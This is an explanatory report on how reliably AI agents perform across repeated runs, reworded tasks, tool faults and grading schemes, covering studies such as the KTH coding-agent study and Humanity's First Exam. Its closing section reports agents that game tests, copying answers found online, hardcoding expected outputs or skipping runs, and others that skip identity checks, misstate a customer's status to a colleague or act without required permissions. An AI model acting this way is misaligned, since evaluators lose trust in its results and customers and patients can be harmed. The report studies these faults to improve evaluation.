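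Hardware can also affect a model's answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, used greedy decoding with 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. When the software stored numbers in a 16-bit format, one small reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of up to 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy hardly varied. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. Still, reasoning models seem especially prone to this variation, because their two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities.

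### Tools, websites and simulated users

Even a model that always gave the same output for the same input would vary between runs if its surroundings changed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents solve problems by typing commands into a computer. At first, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of faults in the test machines. The system stopped any run that exceeded the task's stated memory requirement, even for a moment, which could end runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

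Removing the limits cut these faults from 5.8% to 0.5% and raised the agent's score by 6 points. Not all of that gain came from removing noise, because most of the runs that crashed under the strictest limits would have failed anyway. With more than about three times the stated memory, the agent could also use previously impossible methods, such as installing large software libraries. Anthropic also noticed that success rates shifted with the time of day, perhaps because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but did not measure the shift. Terminal-Bench later used the same method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

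Websites are harder to control. *TimeWarp* (2026) notes that owners update their sites unpredictably, which can make a test's stored answers wrong, and that anti-bot checks can block an agent. The effect on an average score may be small. In *PersonaTrail* (2026), two models browsed live websites at temperature zero in three repeats of a large test, and the standard deviation of their scores was at most 1.4 points. The paper attributes this variation mainly to changes on the web, but numerical differences probably contributed too, and the experiment could not separate the two.

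The simulated customer in tests such as τ-bench is another source of variation. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and had seven models play the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. The study ran each task only once per customer model, so small differences could be due to chance, but the 15-point gap is probably too large for that. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found a difference of nearly 9 points between two simulated customers with GPT-4o as the agent.

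The simulated customers' most common mistake was to give information before the agent asked for it. One opened with a name and phone number, although it was told to wait for questions. Giving information early changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average, but in successful runs the agent made about one fewer tool call.

Real customers probably vary more than simulated ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulated users behaved more uniformly, volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. An agent that gives steady results with simulated customers may therefore be less steady with real ones.

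### How one changed word alters a run

If a chatbot writes "New York City" instead of "Queens, New York", the reader gets nearly the same answer, but an agent's words also determine its next action. Suppose the refund agent writes in one run that it will check the delivery, and in another that it will check the order. In the first run, it opens the courier's record and sees that the lamp arrived twelve days ago. In the second, it opens the sales record and sees a date from five weeks ago. The model calculates each new token from everything in the trajectory so far, so every later step in the two runs starts from different text. The runs can keep diverging even without further randomness.

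*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent had to change a class called Paginator so that a program could loop over its pages. In two runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other.

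In the first run, the agent searched a single file whose location it had assumed. That run failed because the agent put the new code in the wrong place and broke the file. In the second run, the agent searched a whole directory, saw more of the surrounding code, and succeeded. One pair of runs can't prove that the wording caused the failure, since the agent could have gone wrong later for other reasons, but it shows how a different phrase can lead to a different command and then to different information.

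### The KTH study of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran one of the largest studies on this subject. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in open-source software. The agent edits the code, and automated tests check whether the problem is fixed. The researchers tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperatures, and each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 tasks ten times. This produced 60,000 runs with 1.88 million tool calls.

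None of the three models was at the frontier. Qwen3-32B is a mid-sized model popular with researchers, and DeepSWE-preview is a version of it trained further on coding. Devstral-2, from the French company Mistral, had the best results on this benchmark among models that anyone can download, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. They tested no closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, the best of which were far ahead of all three by late 2026. ThinkingBox shows that much stronger models also give mixed results on many tasks, but the exact figures from KTH may not apply to them.

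Most published scores come from a single round, meaning one attempt at each task. In the KTH study, the best and worst of ten identical rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination of model and scaffold. DeepSWE-preview, for example, scored from 28.8% to 32.4% in a scaffold called nano-agent. A developer who compares two agents after one round each could easily mistake a difference of this size for an improvement.

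The table gives the average score over ten rounds, with the standard deviation in points. The recommended temperatures were 0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
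| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs. The spread rose in four, but ten rounds are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely, so the increases could be due to chance. DeepSWE-preview also solved far fewer tasks at temperature zero, and its score fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

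How early the runs diverge helps explain this. In the nano-agent scaffold, half of all pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs had diverged by the fifth token at the recommended temperature, and by the 56th at temperature zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the ninth and the 32nd token. At both settings, the median split came within roughly the first 1% of the trajectory, so temperature zero delayed it only slightly and the agent still had nearly all of its work to do. Mehta's short question-answering tasks gave the models fewer chances to diverge, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 could repeat itself exactly there.

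Retries helped a great deal. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Devstral-2 in nano-agent had 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%. The gaps between pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 and 27.1 points. The paper also mentions a gap of 24.9 points between the best and worst cases, but this is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5, so it understates the full range.

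These gaps also show how often two rounds disagree. If an agent's success rate on a task is p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and five runs give mixed results with probability 5p(1 − p)[1 − p(1 − p)]. Because p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, the second probability is between 1.875 and 2.5 times the first. DeepSWE-preview had mixed results on 37.4% of tasks in R2E-Gym, so two rounds disagree on about 15% to 20% of tasks, or 75 to 100 out of 500. Their total scores typically differ by only about two points, or ten tasks, because most of the changes cancel out. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) warns that web agents' totals can also be nearly equal in two rounds while many individual results differ.

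### A retrieval system in daily use

The same thing happens outside benchmarks. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) of Adobe studied a deployed agent that answers questions about software products by searching their documentation. The agent decides what to search for, how many searches to run at once and when to stop. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times and checked whether the agent had retrieved the page known to contain the answer.

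The agent found the right page in 61.5% of all runs. It found the page at least once for 69.4% of questions, and in all ten runs for 50.9%. Results were therefore mixed for 18.5% of questions (about 137), and for these the agent found the page in roughly 57% of runs. Finding the page is only a proxy for answering correctly, since an agent can answer correctly from another page or misread the right one.

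Gupta and colleagues then looked for the step where runs diverged. They paired up the ten runs of each question, which gave 45 pairs per question and 33,255 in total. A language model classified the two answers as having the same meaning in about three quarters of the pairs. For the other 8,092, a program found the first step where the agent's actions differed.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of the 8,092 pairs |
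|---|---|
| Number of simultaneous searches in the first round | 20.1% |
| Other differences in searching | 23.9% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 12.2% |
| Different tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Same searches, different final answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

For example, a question about usage reports led to four simultaneous searches in one run and three in another, with different search terms. Gupta and colleagues conclude that inconsistency comes mainly from how the agent plans its searches. Their evidence for this is weakened because they excluded pairs of runs whose answers agreed. If those pairs differed in their number of searches just as often, that difference would not explain why answers disagree. The shares also depend on the program's cut-offs for counting two searches or two pieces of reasoning as different.

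The final writing step can cause serious errors by itself. In 185 pairs of runs with the same searches, the two answers contradicted each other on a fact. For example, when asked about a type of test environment called a development sandbox, the agent said in one run that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and in another that they can.

### Differences in route and differences in outcome

Much of the variation between runs is harmless. The documentation system's answers shared only some of their wording from one run to the next, but mostly meant the same thing. Checking them for identical text would raise many false alarms.

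Differences in an agent's actions are harder to judge. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order but often gave them different inputs. These differences in input had no clear link with success, since a contact search works equally well for "Alice" and "alice". The choice and order of tools did matter. Agents succeeded in 90.2% of runs where their sequences of tools were most alike, and in 61.2% where they were least alike. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and simulated tools.

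In Mehta's main experiment, which had 200 questions and ten runs of each, models were right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they took at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. The varied routes may not cause the errors, because a hard question can produce both. Once Mehta allowed for the difficulty of the questions, the link between varied routes and errors was clear for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama, and absent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 61% of Claude's errors were on questions where it took only one or two routes across all its runs.

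Small details can matter when an action has consequences. Bellibatlu and colleagues had the same two small models order tests, referrals and medicines in a simulated hospital record system, running each task five times. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order on 43 of the 50 tasks. On 28 of these, the code, the dose or a recorded value differed between runs, and on 26 it placed an order in some runs but not in others. Some orders went to an address that the real record software would reject, although the simulation returned a success message to the agent.

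Pass-or-fail scoring hid much of this variation. On 22 of the 43 tasks, the agent's orders changed from run to run, but the benchmark marked all five runs as failures. No task had five passes and a real difference in what the agent ordered, so the experiment shows more about inconsistency in failed runs than in successful ones. Differences between failures still matter in a hospital, where a missing order and a wrong dose can harm a patient in quite different ways.

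## Testing under changed wording, tools and surroundings

Repeated runs of one task measure how much an agent's results vary when nothing else changes. In use, the task rarely stays exactly the same. Customers word their complaints differently, suppliers update their databases, and payment systems go down. An agent can pass every repeated run and still fail when something like this changes.

The version of the refund agent that misread 03/04/2026 as 3 April had this fault. An engineer who repeated the lamp request a hundred times with the month spelled out would record a hundred successes and miss the fault. More runs under the same conditions give a more precise success rate for those conditions, but don't show how the agent performs under different ones.

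Researchers look for such faults with variant families, which are groups of closely related versions of one task, each with a known correct answer. The idea resembles metamorphic testing, which software engineers have used since the 1990s for programs whose correct output is hard to work out in advance. For example, a tester may not know how many flights a search should return, but can check that lowering the price limit never adds any. Gupta (2026) adapted the method to agents in *ReliabilityBench* by comparing the database states they leave behind. If two requests ask for the same booking, both runs should end with that booking, whatever the agent wrote or did on the way.

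### Building a variant family

Testers first have to choose the range of changes to include. An operational profile, which lists what a system will have to do and how often, can supply the wordings, data formats and faults that the agent is likely to meet. A shop testing a refund agent gains little from changes outside that range, such as dates in Roman numerals, because no customer or database will use them.

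The variants can come from code, a language model or human writers. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) mostly uses code. It creates requests by filling in templates, and a language model only helped to vary the templates' wording. A program attaches the correct tool call to each variant, and the 40 tools are local programs that always return the same output for the same valid input, so the correct answers are known from the start. However, requests built from templates probably resemble one another more than real customers' messages do.

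Language models write more natural variants but can change the task by accident. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of hurried users. One of their sample questions asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city to look up. In an airline example, a customer's three checked bags become "a few bags with me", three in total, which an agent could reasonably take for hand luggage. That example comes from a stronger level of rewriting than the one used for their main results. A filter then removed formatting debris and texts under ten characters, but it would not catch either change.

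Researchers therefore have to confirm that each variant keeps the correct answer or changes it in a known way. Otherwise they will count some of their own mistakes as the agent's. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with 251 families of simple questions that most people could answer. After checking them more closely, they removed 115 because the original question or several variants were ambiguous, had a wrong answer key, changed the task or confused the grading software.

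### Wordings, facts, formats and faults

The table shows a small variant family for the refund task.

| Change | Example | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| None | "My lamp arrived cracked and I'd like a refund." It came twelve days ago. | Approve |
| Paraphrase | "hi, lamp turned up broken, can i get my money back pls" | Approve |
| Different name | The customer bought a vase | Approve |
| Different number | The lamp came 34 days ago | Decline |
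| Data format | The delivery date follows the price and reads 2026-03-04 | Approve |
| Renamed tool | The tool for looking up orders has a new name and description | Approve |
| Temporary fault | The first lookup times out | Try again, then approve |
| Lasting fault | Every lookup fails | Tell the customer that the decision must wait |

The versions with a different correct result are essential. An agent that approved every refund would pass six of the eight, and paraphrases alone would never expose it. Changing the facts also helps to separate skill from memory. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) turned school arithmetic problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers, so that a model could not succeed by recalling a published answer. It tested language models without tools, but researchers now test agents the same way.

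Some tests change the format of the information an agent receives without changing the facts. In one airline example, Rabanser and colleagues changed a departure time from 14:00:00 to 2:00 PM, put the booking status in capitals, renamed the fields and placed the whole record inside another one. They also renamed the inputs that the tools accept. Their software translates the agent's calls back before running them, so the database behaves as before and the original answer key still applies. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) takes 199 tasks from five older tests of tool use and uses a language model to reword the descriptions an agent relies on to learn what each tool does.

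Testing with faults needs more care, because random faults make some runs harder than others. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) attaches a fixed plan of faults to each task and replays it identically every time. The plan can include timeouts, request limits, refused permissions and changes in the input a tool expects. The test also limits how many steps, tool calls and retries an agent may use. Without these limits, an agent could get past many temporary faults by retrying indefinitely.

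*When Tools Fail* (2026) likewise gives every model the same false responses. Some of its tasks can be done with different tools, so a fault tied to one tool would not affect an agent that used another. The software therefore waits until the agent calls any tool in a group of alternatives and makes that one fail. Some faults affect only the first call, while others disable the tool for the rest of the run, so the agent has to find another way to do the task.

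A test's stated fault rate can be much higher than the rate the agent encounters. Rabanser and colleagues set a rate of 20%, but their published pseudocode first retries a failed call up to three times without involving the agent. These retries succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of cases, and the agent sees a fault in only about 2.1% of its calls. Over 20 calls, it has a 35% chance of seeing at least one. *AgentCE-Bench* (2026) rejects each tool call at random with a probability of 10% or 30%. Even the lower rate gives an agent an 88% chance of at least one rejection over 20 calls, and it noticeably reduces performance. Most of the models Rabanser and colleagues tested scored close to the maximum for handling faults, perhaps partly because their test was mild.

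### Averages, worst cases and the robustness ratio

Suppose the refund agent succeeds in 98% of runs with the original request, 96% with a paraphrase, 97% with reordered fields and 50% with a numeric date. Its average over the four versions is 85%, and its worst case is 50%. The probability that it gets one run of each version right is the product of the four rates, 46%. With four runs of each version, the probability that it gets all 16 runs right is about 4%.

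An average weighted by how often each version occurs best predicts how many customers will get the right decision. Engineers can use the worst case to decide what to repair first. An all-correct score suits a company that would reject an agent over any failure in the family, but it falls as testers add versions and runs, so all-correct scores are comparable only if they come from the same number of versions and the same number of runs.

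Worst-case scores have a similar weakness. If an agent's true success rate is 80% on each of ten versions, and engineers run each version five times, the lowest of the ten observed rates will average about 51%, even though the changes had no effect. This happens because the engineers are selecting the lowest result from ten small samples, so they should run the apparent worst version again before they believe its score.

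Rabanser and colleagues use a ratio instead:

robustness ratio = accuracy under change / baseline accuracy, capped at 1

The refund agent averages 81% on the three changed versions, so its ratio is 0.81/0.98, or 0.83. A separate ratio for each change is more useful here. The ratios are 0.98 for the paraphrase, 0.99 for the reordered fields and 0.51 for the numeric date.

The cap keeps every score between 0 and 1, but it hides improvements. If an agent scores 60% on the original wording and 66% on the variants, its ratio is 1.1 but is reported as 1. The rise could mean that the original wording was confusing, or that the variants gave away part of the answer, as the question about Paris did.

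The cap also makes random error look like a weakness in the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks with or without a change, and engineers test it once on 100 tasks under each condition. Chance will push the uncapped ratio above 1 about as often as below it. The cap reduces the ratios above 1 to exactly 1 and leaves the rest unchanged, so the reported ratio averages about 0.97 even though the change does not affect the agent.

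Even without a cap, the ratio compares only totals. If an agent solved the first 80 of 100 tasks at baseline and the last 80 after a change, its ratio would be 1, even though 40 tasks had different results. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by publishing both accuracies, the uncapped ratio and the results for each task.

### Combining changes with repetition

A score can fall after a paraphrase even if the paraphrase had no effect, because scores differ between identical rounds, as in the KTH study of coding agents. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) therefore measures how much a score varies when nothing changes, and compares this with the variation under matched changes to the prompt, the text that tells the agent what to do. Only variation beyond that seen when nothing changes is evidence that wording matters.

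*AgentPerturb* (2026) pairs each ordinary run with 12 changed runs, one for each kind of change. It then compares models by how far each one's score falls relative to its unchanged score. Over many tasks, this can show which kinds of change lower scores the most on average, but not whether a change caused any particular task to fail, since a second ordinary run might have failed as well.

In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta tested agents with repeated runs, changed wording and faults together. The test has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. One travel task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob, and a program checks that Bob has a confirmed reservation on that flight. Gupta ran Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o twice in each combination of two scaffolds, three levels of rewording, and faults or no faults.

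Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% at the strongest level of rewording, which added irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The robustness ratio was therefore 0.91. Each rate comes from 160 runs, so the fall is 14 runs, and the 20 underlying tasks are too few for a precise figure. When faults were also introduced, the reported share of tasks that succeeded twice was 84.0%.

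The comparison between faults is weaker still. The agents succeeded in 75 of 80 runs (93.8%) with limits on the number of requests and 79 of 80 (98.8%) with timeouts, a difference of only four runs. Gupta advises companies to expect 70% to 80% in practice from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. None of the measured falls was that large at the top of the range, and both models were old by the time the paper appeared. The test design is more valuable than the numbers because it can reveal an agent that handles rewording and faults separately but not together.

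### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind published a much larger test of repetition and variation, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. It has 544 simple questions in 136 families of four, each an original and three variants. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or alter the layout of a picture, which may change the correct answer. Kelly and colleagues asked each of 18 models every question six times, without giving them tools.

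The top five models were right in 96% to 98% of single runs but averaged 85.8% on a score called family pass^4. This is the probability that all 16 runs are correct when each of the four questions in a family is run four times. The researchers estimate pass^4 for each question with the unbiased formula, multiply the four results and average over the families. A question with one failure in six runs has a pass^4 of one third, so a single failure can lower a family's score by two thirds.

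If errors were independent, the expected score for 16 runs would be 0.97¹⁶, or 61%. The score of 85.8% is much higher, which suggests that the errors are not independent. Although 85.8% is close to 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, that is the expected score for only one run of each question.

The table compares the actual scores with two calculations from the published averages. The first assumes that all 16 runs are independent and equally likely to succeed. The second uses the model's actual pass^4 on single questions and assumes only that the questions in a family are independent.

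| Model | pass@1 | Expected if all runs are independent | Expected if only questions are independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 83.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81.1% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77.4% | 80.5% |

The actual scores are far above those from the first calculation because repeated runs of the same question usually give the same result. GPT-6.2 Astra has a pass@1 of 97.8%, a pass^4 of 97.5% and a pass@4 of 97.9%. It fails about 2% of the questions nearly every time and gets almost all the others right every time, so retries hardly help.

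The scores are only slightly above the second calculation, so success on one question gives little assurance about its variants. If success depended only on the skill that a family shares, a model would pass or fail all four questions together, and GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 would be close to 97.5%. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, while the model answered the other three correctly in all six runs. Someone who repeated only one of the four questions could therefore easily miss a failure. This share does not prove that the models are unusually sensitive to small changes, because rare failures scattered at random would also mostly fall in separate families.

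Different models often failed the same variant. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with a single variant, and 78 of the 108 runs on it failed. The other three questions had 11 failures in total. Reviewers had checked that the questions in this family were clear and shared the same logic. The variant may have some feature that people do not notice but that is hard for models, in which case the four questions are equally difficult only for people.

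Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to solve these tasks, because nearly every model had a family pass@4 of 99% or more. But that score requires only one success in 16 runs over four different questions, so a model can reach 100% while failing one question in a family every time. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and these failures look more like gaps in ability than inconsistency.

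Most of the wrong answers came from mistakes in perceiving an image (73% when one language model classified the errors, 72% when a second did). The most common of these mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the test's questions, which only partly explains why they account for so many errors. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only families and 64% to 89% on families with images.

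Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions.

The scores do not measure how often these models fail on everyday questions, because the researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five models failed it in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. When they cut each family from five questions to four, they dropped a flawed variant if there was one, and otherwise an easy one. These choices lower the scores and probably scatter the failures more widely within families. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished writing the questions, so those models were not used in the filters that required a failure. But the tested models' answers did inform the later audit and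 the choice of which variant to drop, so the final selection was not fully independent of them.

A comparison with people is also difficult. Four people each tried every original question once, without tools, and were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the top models' pass@1. No one measured how often a person would get 16 questions right in a row. The rate would be about 21% if people's errors were independent, but they probably are not. In the larger set of original questions before the final selection, people also did best on vision, where the models did worst.

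The test is narrower than an agent's work because each run is one question and one answer. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that faults in tools or scaffolds would not affect the results. An agent that reads screenshots or scanned invoices depends on the same visual skills, but it may be able to zoom in or check a figure against a database. It may also act on a miscount before anyone notices.

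### Rigid grading and sensitivity to wording

Earlier studies found that small changes to a prompt could greatly shift a model's score and even reverse the ranking of several models. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity came from the grading. Many test programs accept an answer only in a fixed form, so they can mark a correct answer wrong if a new prompt leads a model to write "the second option" instead of "B". Other programs ignore the written answer and compare the probabilities the model gives to the options.

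The researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 versions of the instructions for each set. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of the small model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid grading, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The rankings of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between versions rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a set of mathematics problems, grading with a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly steady results.

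This is good evidence that average scores and rankings depend less on wording than people had thought, but it is much weaker evidence about individual questions. When human graders checked 50 questions from each set, they gave the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings for only 73% of questions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was only 52%. Hua and colleagues regard 73% as high agreement, and it may be for comparing models, but a customer whose refund depends on the wording of a request would not consider it high.

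The human check used only Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1-mini, so current models may do better. The models always chose the most likely next token, which rules out random sampling as the cause of the changed verdicts. Rounding differences could still have changed a few answers, and one answer per wording is not enough to measure how many.

Newer agent tests reduce the problem of rigid grading by checking what an agent did. In *ReliabilityBench*, a program inspects the final records, so an unusual phrase in the agent's reply cannot turn a correct booking into a failure. Rigid grading therefore does not explain the fall from 96.9% to 88.1%, though the irrelevant details and corrections added in that test are larger changes than rewording. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed considerably in their sensitivity to paraphrase, both on τ-bench, which checks a database, and on GAIA, a set of research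 questions with short answers. GAIA requires an exact match apart from some differences in format, so rigid grading may still explain some of the sensitivity measured there.

In Humanity's First Exam, a language model compared each answer with the correct one under rules that allowed for different formats. A second model reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged that only 3% might have been acceptable. The top five models failed about 3.1% of runs. If 3% of those failures were grading errors, they would affect about 0.09% of runs, and removing them would raise family pass^4 by at most 1.5 points, compared with a shortfall of 14 points. The true share of grading errors could be higher for the best models, because flawed questions can make up more of the remaining failures when a model has solved nearly all the sound ones.

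The two studies also changed different things. Hua and colleagues reworded the instructions but kept the questions the same, while the variants in Humanity's First Exam alter names, layouts and often the correct answer. A model could therefore handle a refund request correctly however politely or bluntly it is worded, but still misread the date on the order.

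## Correct results reached by faulty means

Suppose the refund agent approves the lamp refund without opening the policy, because customers who report damage usually get their money back. The decision is correct, and it will be correct however often someone repeats the request. But the method is unreliable, because the agent would also wrongly approve a refund for a lamp that arrived 34 days ago.

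### Luck and shortcuts

Some correct results are lucky guesses. If the refund agent finds two delivery dates for the lamp and picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of being right in each run and about a 3% chance of being right in all five. In a test with 100 such tasks, the agent would therefore look perfectly consistent on about three.

Other correct results come from shortcuts, which produce the result a test rewards without the work it was meant to measure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects many examples from agents' logs. Some agents that had to answer questions by researching the web found the test's questions and answers online and copied the answers. In hacking exercises, where a secret string proves a successful break-in, agents found the string in other people's published solutions. Coding agents looked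 up the real fix in a later version of the project, or wrote programs with the expected answers built in. One agent had to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper by running the paper's code, but read the results from text files instead.

An agent can also skip a safeguard without any visible harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that changes a booking correctly but doesn't verify the caller's identity, because the caller has already given a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, but anyone who guessed a reference could get into an account the same way.

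The table shows which kinds of test can catch each of these faults.

| Fault | Repeated runs | Changed conditions | Reading the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Yes, with enough runs | Often | Yes, if the log shows that nothing supported the choice |
| Skipped identity check | No, if the agent always skips it | Only if one caller is an impostor | Yes |
| Answer found online | No | Only if the new answer is not online | Yes |
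| Program that returns the expected answers | No | Only if the tests use new inputs | Yes |

Repeating a test exposes guesses because luck varies between runs, but a shortcut can work every time. Changing the test conditions exposes a shortcut only if the change removes the cue that the shortcut depends on. For example, an agent that looks up answers can probably still find them after the questions are paraphrased. This is part of why Rabanser and colleagues suggest generating new test items.

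Reading the trajectory can reveal luck and shortcuts, but some shortcuts don't appear in it. If a model memorised an answer during training, the log will contain no web visit, and the model may still write a plausible derivation. Testing the model on a variant of the task with new facts is a better way to detect memorisation.

### Comparing the final records

Many agent tests, including τ-bench and ThinkingBox, mainly compare the database at the end of a run with the expected one. This comparison takes little compute, always gives the same result for the same final database, and lets the agent take any route. However, it misses faults that don't change the final database.

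*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) describes a τ-bench run in which a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation for a delayed flight. The agent looked up the account, which listed an ordinary membership, but then transferred the case to a human colleague with a note calling the customer a Gold member. The run passed because the agent had looked up the customer and left the database unchanged, but a colleague who trusted the note might have paid compensation the customer was not entitled to.

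The comparison can also reject good work that the test's designers did not foresee. In another run, a simulated customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy did not allow her to cancel. The agent correctly refused and later offered her a new flight for $186. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not book it. The run passed because the database stayed unchanged, as the test required. If the agent had made the booking, which the policy allowed, the run would have failed.

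Designers can make some steps visible by requiring a record of them. In ThinkingBox's IT tasks, for example, the expected records include approvals, so Li and colleagues can reject a run in which the agent grants access without one. An agent that checks someone's identity by asking a question in a conversation leaves no such record.

### Required steps and their order

A stricter test lists the steps a run must contain. *PolicyGuide* (2026) does this for telephone support tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Two of the researchers separately derived the required steps and their order from the company's policy and support manual, then resolved the differences between their lists. The agent has to identify the customer, diagnose the fault before trying to fix it, get consent, make corrections in the right order and confirm that the fix worked.

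A run counted as valid only if it reached the right final state and met every applicable requirement. The researchers ran each system 160 times. Their own system produced valid runs 56.2% of the time, compared with 17.5% for ReAct (a common scaffold in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting) and 13.1% for PolicyGuard. Because the researchers wrote the requirements and also built the highest-scoring system, the two may share assumptions about how the work should be done.

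Checks on the order of an agent's steps go wrong when they allow only one order though others would also work. An agent has to diagnose a problem before repairing it, but the refund agent can read the policy before or after it looks up the purchase.

### Rules checked at each action

A test can check whether each action is allowed when the agent takes it. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) contains 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people get care from insurers, clinics and suppliers. Before each protected action, a program checks that the agent has the necessary permission, such as the patient's consent to share records, that it has confirmed the facts it uses, and that the case does not prohibit the action. Any sequence of actions that follows these rules is acceptable, and some goals have several acceptable end states.

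The researchers ran 14 models three times on each case, for 1,974 runs. Agents achieved every required result in 921 runs but broke at least one rule in 254 of these (28%). In 164 of the 254, the agent lacked a permission. Claude Opus 5 achieved every required result in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%. Grok 4.6 also achieved every result without breaking a rule in 52.5% of its runs, although it achieved the results in only 66.0% overall.

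Successful runs that broke a rule took 80 steps on average, compared with 56 for those that broke none, so these agents were not saving effort. When the same model had both kinds of run on the same case, the run that broke a rule was usually longer.

The breaches also tended to recur. Of the 658 combinations of model and case, 256 had a permission breach in at least one of three runs, and 68% of those had breaches in two or all three. If the same number of combinations had been affected but breaches had been independent and equally likely in every run, only about 16% of those affected would have had more than one. Judging agents only by their consistency across runs would therefore make many of them look more dependable than they are, because they reach the right result in the same wrong way.

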